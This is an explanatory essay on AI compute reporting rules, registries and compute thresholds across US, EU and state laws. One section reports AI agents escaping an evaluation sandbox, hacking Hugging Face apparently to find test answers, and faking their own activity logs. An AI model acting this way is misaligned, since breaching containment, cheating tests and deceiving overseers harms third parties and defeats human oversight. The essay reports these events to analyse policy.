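# Mandatory compute reporting and registries for AI training: the arguments for and against

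## What compute reporting rules require, and who disputes them

Compute reporting is a legal duty to tell a government about very large AI training runs, or about the computing clusters (many chips on one fast network) that can carry them out. It entered US policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Between those dates, the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a notification duty for the makers of the largest models. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the size of a training run to decide which companies must give the state information. These rules differ in what they require, though people often argue about them as if they were one rule. One requires information about the computing itself, while others require little more than a name, an address and a list of owners.

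### Why a legislator would count operations

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and chips do the arithmetic for every adjustment. Each addition or multiplication is an operation, usually abbreviated FLOP (for floating-point operation, after the way computers store fractions). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would then be the number of operations a chip performs per second. The two are easy to confuse because some rules set a limit on each.

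A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. Most US rules set it at 10^26 operations, which the article puts at roughly five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high.

Reporting rules use training compute as a stand-in for danger, which nobody can measure in a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and others can in principle verify the figure afterwards. Compute also loosely tracks what models can do. As it grows, along with the data and the number of weights, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly and fairly regularly. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but at around 2 × 10^22 operations performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute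 such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. That may not reassure a regulator much, since it often matters whether the answer is right. If abilities can appear without warning as models grow, there is a case for knowing who is training large models.

Training runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so a high compute threshold means most university groups and small companies don't have to report, even without separate exemptions.

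Even so, compute is a poor measure of danger. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, and that many techniques applied after the main training run have the same effect as a fivefold increase, with a few exceeding twentyfold. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. When researchers set the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The article therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter to pick out models for a closer look. Evidence that compute measures danger poorly is not enough to show that it is a poor filter.

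### Report, registration, registry, licence

A report gives the government information about an activity that the company remains free to carry on. Registration mainly provides details about the company itself, such as its name, address, owners and a contact. The authority can punish a company for failing to provide these details, but it cannot refuse the registration. A registry is a list that an authority keeps of developers, models, chips or data centres. It is usually built from registrations, though officials could compile one from other records, and it is public only if they publish it. A licence is permission, which an authority can refuse to grant.

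The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a registration requirement that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administering office's costs. This is still registration because the statement consists of the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the Act contains no test that a company could fail and no procedure for rejecting a statement. A company that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The office must also keep a public registry by publishing the names of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

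Some proposals combine several of these duties. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King combined notice of development, evaluation of the model and a licence before deployment. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register in advance and run benchmarks, and developers of higher-compute models to submit a safety plan and wait for a permit. An opponent of such a package may object to the permit but not to the registration, and a defender who calls the package "only reporting" leaves out the permit.

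### The reporting clause of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industry and national defence. The requirement applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", what the order called dual-use foundation models. Roughly, these are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

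Such companies had to keep the government informed about any training under way or planned, and about how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any testing the company had done of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence events, or copy itself.

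Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order set interim thresholds for both duties. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that limit would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because real training never reaches the theoretical maximum. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, four months before the repeal.

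The clause did not list a model's training compute among the things to report, though people often describe the rule as compute reporting. It required a figure for computing power only for clusters. For a model, the number of operations determined whether the developer had to report at all. A company that reported because of the 10^26-operation threshold still revealed a lower bound, since reporting meant that it had crossed the threshold or might soon do so.

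### The laws at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on July 6.

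All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must file | With whom | From when | Penalty |
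|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification duty | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, with the information needed to demonstrate this | European Commission | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
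| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: summaries of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers: disclosure statement every two years; internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 | Large developers: $1,000 a day for a missing statement; up to $1 million for a first violation of other duties, $3 million for later ones |
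| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers: disclosure statement every year; internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months; redacted report of an annual independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents and audits also to the Attorney General | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Large developers: as in New York |

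The states also require companies to post a transparency report on their websites for each new frontier model, and large developers must also post a framework for managing catastrophic risk (in Illinois only from 2028). New York has already opened a registration portal (The Paypers, 2026).

Summaries of these laws can be inaccurate. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say that New York's law has a requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs and a definition of catastrophe that starts at 100 people. The amended New York text has no cost requirement, and its definition starts at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, as in Illinois.

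Of the four laws, only the EU's requires information about the compute itself. Article 52 of the AI Act obliges the provider to send the information necessary to demonstrate that its model has met the threshold, which presumably means a compute figure or an estimate of one. The three state laws use compute only to determine who is covered. In New York and Illinois, transparency reports must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, but the reports need not state how many operations the training took. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six obligations for California, none of which is to report that number. New York and Illinois could start requiring compute figures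 without a new statute, since in both states the disclosure statement must contain all the information that the administering office or agency requires.

There is no federal counterpart. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that no single US federal law is aimed at developers of highly capable AI systems, and that no broad federal rule requires them to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 executive order on advanced AI that expands voluntary oversight without introducing formal licensing. In the states, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, which are different from compute filings. The statutes alone do not require any US company to send a training compute figure to any of these three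 states. The US dispute over compute reporting is therefore mostly about a revoked order, proposals, and what the state laws might become.

### The parties

Open-source advocates want developers to be free to publish their models' weights, and everyone else to be free to download, study and alter them. Reporting duties that are routine for a closed company can be awkward for an open-weight model. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report who possessed a model's weights and how the company protected them, but once the weights are free to download, anyone can possess them and the company no longer protects them. New York and Illinois count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model, so a small company that adapts somebody else's open-weight model might be unsure whether the original's 10^26 operations count as its own.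 If they do, the company falls below the revenue floor for the disclosure statement but still owes the transparency report and incident reports, which are required of frontier developers of every size. However, the civil penalties for breaching those duties apply only to large developers, and New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible with little or no state control. On reporting rules they tend to side with libertarians and free-market think tanks, whose distrust of regulators is broader. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* and urged Congress to set a national framework before the states could import "European-style technocratic regulatory policies". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre,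 pointed out that Biden took his authority for the reporting clause from the Defense Production Act. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a constitutional case. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* warns that some state proposals risk breaking up the national market. Thierer and a16z are arguing about state AI laws in general, and a case against a filing duty in particular needs a further argument.

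Trade associations speak for the companies that would do the filing. A new form costs some members more than others, depending on their size, but none benefits from answering the same question three times. The associations can point to differences among the state laws. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The disclosure statement lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois, and both states charge large developers a share of the cost of administration. Levi and colleagues call the result a patchwork, and note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The bill met little opposition in the Illinois legislature, where LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. New York and Illinois offer some relief by letting a developer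 meet the state's incident-reporting duty through compliance with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. An association can oppose state filings and support a single federal one without contradiction, so it helps to check which of the two a given statement is about.

Defenders of reporting rules include Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names as the bill's sponsors. The New York legislature argued in the RAISE Act's findings that disclosure has to be mandatory and standardised because, although the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, not every developer provides consistent and sufficient information. Some defenders want more than reporting. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites scholars and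 developers who support a licensing or registration regime.

### Three objections, and two meanings of "trivial"

Critics make three main objections. First, reports take companies time and money to prepare but give the government little useful information, because training compute is a poor guide to what a model will do. Second, a registry of who builds AI, and where, makes abuse by officials and theft by outsiders more likely. Third, even a reporting rule that may look harmless creates the threshold, office and list that a later government would need to require licences.

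Both sides of the first objection call reporting trivial, but they mean different things. Defenders mean that it costs almost nothing, because a developer already knows its own address and how much computing it has paid for. Critics mean that the government learns almost nothing from the report. Both claims can be true, and for New York's disclosure statement both nearly are. The daily penalty for not filing is also small. Over a year it comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company in scope, though the Act leaves room for other penalties on top.

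Even if reporting costs little, its defenders still have to show what an official would do differently after reading a report. Critics have to explain why a registry would be dangerous if the filings in it are uninformative. They could answer that a filing may reveal little about whether a model is harmful but a good deal about how much its owner is spending, and where. That answer is fairly good for the location and computing power of a cluster, which had to be reported under Executive Order 14110. It is weaker for a published list of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because their names were already public.

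## Deciding what the reports are for

A filing is useful if it lets officials do something they otherwise could not, or do it sooner. Advocates of compute reporting usually want it to help officials prepare for more capable models, check that developers obey existing law, and respond when something goes wrong. All three are hard without knowing who is training what. It is less clear how much a filing would add to what officials can already read in the news.

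### The case for government visibility

In July 2023 an adviser to OpenAI, a former California Supreme Court justice and a technology publisher proposed that governments keep a list of the largest AI models. Their proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), started from the fact that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. The companies themselves could only guess what their competitors had built.

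Under the proposal, each government would register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4. Developers would have to tell the registry, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration.

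Together, the last two rules make the scheme closer to a licence than the word "registry" suggests, because a government that removes a model from the list also takes it off the market. The scheme still counts as registration because the proposal mentions removing models for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, but not for being dangerous.

The clearest benefit is to enforcement. Export controls and bans on biological weapons already bind AI companies, but officials can hardly apply them to a model they have never heard of. In *AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) compare model registration to company registration, which identifies someone who can accept legal papers on the company's behalf. They also expect regular figures on compute, data and model size to help officials forecast when models will gain particular abilities. A registry would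 also give officials someone to call in an emergency.

Hadfield and her co-authors also expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from evasive ones, since anyone who avoids such a light duty may deserve a closer look. This is less convincing. Officials won't know that a developer is missing from the registry unless they learn about the training run some other way. They could then prosecute the developer for not registering, which may be useful, but the registry wouldn't have helped them find the developer.

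Hadfield and colleagues' final argument applies even if AI companies are careful. They think it is undemocratic that only people inside the companies can see how the technology is developing, when the executives in charge have a legal duty to shareholders. A confidential registry would fix only part of this, because officials would see more but the public would still depend on what officials and companies decided to share.

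### What a model registry would record

McKernon and colleagues would have developers file the following before they release a model to the public:

- the company's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, and the model's name and status;
- whether the weights, training data and source code are open;
- the model's size, both in total parameters (another word for weights) and in the average number active during use;
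- training compute, including later retraining and fine-tuning;
- the amount and type of training data (the paper's summary adds provenance, but its detailed recommendations would not at first require sources or copyright status);
- a high-level description of the architecture, too general for a competitor to copy;
- the total computing capacity of the hardware, and the name of any cloud provider, but not the location of the machines;
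- the security measures that protect the weights, data and code;
- the methods and results of any tests the developer has run, with no particular test required;
- what the model does and its main uses;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published the same month as the paper, would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought reporting that often would put constant administrative pressure on companies and probably give officials little more information.

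Training compute is one of eleven entries, and the test results and security measures might be useful even if the compute figure is not. The objection that the reports are worthless is therefore much stronger against a rule that asks only for compute, and the EU's notification duty, taken on its own, comes fairly close to being such a rule.

### The objection that the reports are worthless

Epoch AI, a research organisation, already publishes estimates of how much compute went into well-known models. McKernon and colleagues used its list to check that no existing model had reached their proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. A critic can reasonably ask why companies should file a number that the registry's own advocates could look up. The number is also a rough guide to danger, and the office that receives it may have nobody who can interpret it.

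The reply is that Epoch's estimates depend on what companies publish. An outsider can work out training compute from a model's size and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a company publishes none of this, the estimate becomes a guess, and outsiders have less to work with as more developers of closed models withhold it. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues already lacked the number of active parameters for some models. The largest training set they could find in Epoch's data belonged to Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, but that may only show that Meta published the figure. If so, open-source critics are right about their own models, because the government would learn very little from a developer that has already published its model's size, data and compute, though it would learn more from a closed developer.

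A report can also arrive earlier than outside estimates, which usually begin once a company has announced a model. Executive Order 14110 covered training that was under way or planned. The 2024 registry proposal gives up this advantage because developers would register only before public release. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm before then, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing. They still chose the later date because earlier registration would need far more government infrastructure and yield less reliable information. The early-warning argument for reporting therefore supports something closer to the executive order than to this registry.

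Reporting laws can also punish dishonesty. California's SB 53 penalises large developers for materially false statements about their compliance, as The National Law Review explains, whereas nobody can fine a company because Epoch's estimate of its compute was wrong. But a penalty works only if someone can detect the lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

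Vagueness is a bigger problem than lying. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose about risk and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage it. A company could comply with a truthful document that helps no one. A compute figure is better in this respect because it is a number that someone else can check. McKernon and colleagues would require it to be within 10% of an independent assessment, so outside estimators like Epoch would make the filings more useful rather than replace them.

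The critics are mostly right about staffing. McKernon and colleagues concede that a registry may need more resources than a government budget allows. They answer that running one would train the officials the government lacks, which is plausible in the long run but wouldn't help with the first year's filings. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the same point about state agencies in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, arguing that if reports sit in an office with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. They want agencies to have technical staff and to share reports with people who can act on them, and they find it odd that some state laws restrict sharing information about companies' internal use of AI.

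The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had suggested something similar in 2024 for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that would have received reports under the proposed rule. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended setting clear criteria for passing information to other bodies and tagging reports about particular issues so that the right people would see them. It also described a more ambitious option, in which BIS could act as a clearing house that sorts all the reports first. These ideas are sensible, but they also show how much work has to happen after a company submits a report.

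### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages and used it to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

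International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

If the reporting clause of Executive Order 14110 had still been in force and the unreleased model had crossed 10^26 operations, the government would have learned before July that OpenAI was training a very large model. That would have surprised nobody, but the clause also covered the results of hacking tests. An official who read those results in the spring might have asked how OpenAI contained its models during such tests.

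But the official would have had to think of the question. A compute figure would not have revealed that OpenAI was going to run the test with the filters off, or that the sandbox had a way out. The clause covered security against outside attackers, but in this case the models themselves escaped. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would have done worse, since it would have had no entry for the unreleased model.

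Filings might have helped a little with the response to the attack. For several days Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose. An official with a list of developers that had unreleased models with strong hacking skills, and an emergency contact for each, could have phoned them all in an afternoon. That could have identified the developer a few days sooner, though most people who follow AI could have named the likeliest ones from memory.

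This case supports the critics of compute reporting, at least if the report contains little besides compute. Incident reporting is a better fit because it covers what went wrong. Yet California's incident-reporting law was in force that July and didn't lead to a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

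The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth could apply here. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

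KQED reads this as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. They were less sure about the other conditions. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they doubted that an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

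The first of those doubts now looks weaker. In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This illustrates a flaw that Arnold and Llerena see in the definition. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive before it can tell whether to file a report, but much of the report's purpose is to establish whether the model was deceptive.

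A filing would have contained little detail anyway. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how and how quickly the company detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

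The last question may matter most. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. If the law had required reports of escapes that hurt nobody, California might have had a warning two months before the attack. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, the state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

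OpenAI filled some of the gap through voluntary disclosure, on its own terms. It gave METR and Redwood access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem, which are among the first things a regulator would ask about.

Still, companies can only report what they notice. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. A duty to report would be useful only if a monitoring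 duty like this came first.

*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a sceptical Substack post, objects that incident reporting, audits and the other proposed remedies do nothing about sandbox design, which is where the failure was. Reporting does not repair a sandbox, but officials could have learned from a report of an earlier escape which sandbox to ask about.

### What California has done with its reports

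California's law, SB 53, took effect a year before New York's and Illinois's, so it offers the first evidence of how a US state uses such filings. In November the Carnegie Endowment published a study of how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to the dilemma that regulating too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check. Later rules can then build on what officials have learned.

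On this view, a filing can be worthwhile even if nobody acts on it immediately. That is a reasonable purpose, but it depends on someone collecting the filings and comparing them. Singer and colleagues list basic choices that California faces at this stage, including how to triage information about AI incidents. They also say the state will need to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, so the office has at least some of this expertise.

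Outsiders have little way to judge what that office does with them. CalMatters (2025) reports that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and that lawmakers and the governor may receive them in redacted form. The office will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, which suggests the filings had not yet done much to inform the legislature.

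The state's most forceful action, its lawsuit against OpenAI, draws instead on the company's public disclosures and on what it told the Attorney General's office. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The figure of 80 incidents supports both sides of the argument about reporting. California obtained it without a filing, which suggests that investigative powers can provide some of the same information. But the state obtained it after the attack, from a company that it accuses of stonewalling.

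Two days after the suit, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a group of advisers that included Hadfield. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, by contrast, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approvals, because this leaves companies room to experiment. The two positions are compatible on incident reports, since a state could lower the threshold for reporting and still leave companies free to decide how they build and test their models.

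### Asking for different facts

Some proposals would keep the duty to report but change what companies must report. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It was aimed at federal policymakers, as a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. California's advisers also want more transparency about AI systems that design their own successors, and would let the state cap that work.

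A compute report would miss any progress that came from better training methods instead of larger runs, which is the reason to also ask companies how they use AI in research. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between companies' internal and public models to widen as AI speeds up research, and think governments should pay more attention to the internal ones. But it is hard to decide what to count. Compute reports can at least use operations as a common unit, while two companies could truthfully describe the same use of AI in research very differently.

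In its comments to BIS, IAPS recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties, so that the government would not depend entirely on a company's official account. It also wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the quarterly schedule, in case of a sudden breakthrough. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and its law protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. Even so, the state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. If that is true, officials might have learned more about the months before July from a confidential channel than from a compute figure, because the people who saw the early escapes worked at OpenAI.

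## Deciding who must report

A reporting law must specify who has to report. Nearly every rule so far starts from training compute, and much of the technical argument about reporting is over whether that was a sensible place to start. The papers that set out the two positions date from 2024, when no known model had used at least 10^26 operations in training. A few have since, so it is now possible to check some of what each side expected.

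### Why regulators chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give six reasons for using training compute as a threshold. The most important, and by their own account probably the most controversial, is that compute correlates with risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so people can misuse them for worse things and more people come to depend on them.

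The other reasons are practical. Compute is easy to calculate and known early. It is also tied to cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so one chip would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a developer used without seeing the model or the data. A compute threshold is also hard to game. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test to avoid having to report, but using less compute with the same methods produces a model that is actually weaker.

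Some measures, such as tests of a model's abilities or counts of its users, are better indicators of risk than training compute, but they are available too late for a reporting duty that begins during training.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society could cope if they did.

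Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. A crude measure can decide who gets a closer look, and the closer look can decide who has to do anything expensive. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach with online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the risks it creates, although having many users does not make a platform harmful. By this standard, compute is easily good enough to decide who files a report, but far too crude to decide who gets a licence.

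### Capable models below the line

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reaches the opposite conclusion, calling the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that trains language models.

Much of Hooker's evidence is small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also easily outperforms BLOOM, although it has only 4.5% as many weights. Hooker also looked at two years of entries on a public leaderboard for open models, and found that more and more models with over 13 billion weights scored worse than the best model under that size.

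These comparisons count weights, but a threshold counts operations, which also depend on how much data the developer trains the model on. None of the models just named appears on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations. Hooker's examples therefore show that size is a poor guide among smaller models, especially across generations, but not that the most capable model of any given year was a small one. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds on the AI news site Transformer, replies that frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so dangerous abilities will probably appear in those models first.

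That may be right, but cleaner data and better training methods let later developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, equivalent to a doubling of compute about every nine months, the compute needed for a given level of performance will fall by a factor of about 100 in five years. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 10^24 in 2031, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With a fixed threshold, officials would learn when a dangerous ability first appeared, but not who had it five years later. That is fine for early warning, but much less useful to an office that is supposed to keep track of everyone who could build such a model.

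*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) generally favours using compute to govern AI, but concedes that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of the mechanisms it describes.

Some techniques weaken the link more quickly. One is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that this can cut the compute needed by up to ten times. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason at length or try many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Every answer requires the extra compute, so this method is less useful for a mass scam than for someone who needs one very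 good answer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both techniques among the threats to compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. Existing rules do not address some of these techniques and are unclear about others, so developers may be able to stay below a threshold legally.

Thresholds also cover models that few people worry about. Epoch AI's list includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though their compute is a guess. These models can cause harm, but they are unlikely to help someone design a pathogen. Hooker points out that toxic text and leaks of private data are common in models far below either threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, warns that the rules could draw safety staff away from such present-day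 problems.

When a threshold only triggers a duty to file a report, missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one. The harmless model's developer has to do some paperwork, but officials don't hear about the dangerous model at all. Hooker's complaint that capable models escape the threshold is therefore more serious here than the complaint that harmless models are caught. The complaint about harmless models would matter more if the threshold triggered an expensive audit.

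She also complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. This seems fair, since the EU and the US looked at much the same evidence and chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and Heim and Koessler admit that nobody knows with much confidence where risk begins.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Another common objection is that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover everyone. As computing gets cheaper, start-ups will be able to afford training runs that only very large companies can afford today, though how soon depends on how fast prices fall.

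If a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a little under half its rated speed, then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $140 million. Heim and Koessler estimate half as much, $70 million, using a similar rent of $1.80, so they must be assuming that the chips run much closer to full speed. Their estimate covers only the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments.

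Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. If rents follow, the $140 million falls like this:

| Years from now | Cost if computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years | Cost if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 5 | $27 million | $35 million |
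| 10 | $5 million | $9 million |
| 15 | $1 million | $2 million |

Rents may fall more slowly than this while chips are scarce, but the critics are right about the direction. They exaggerate when they say "everyone", since a start-up with investors could plausibly afford $27 million in 2031 but most university departments could not, and the price won't fall to $1 million for about fifteen years.

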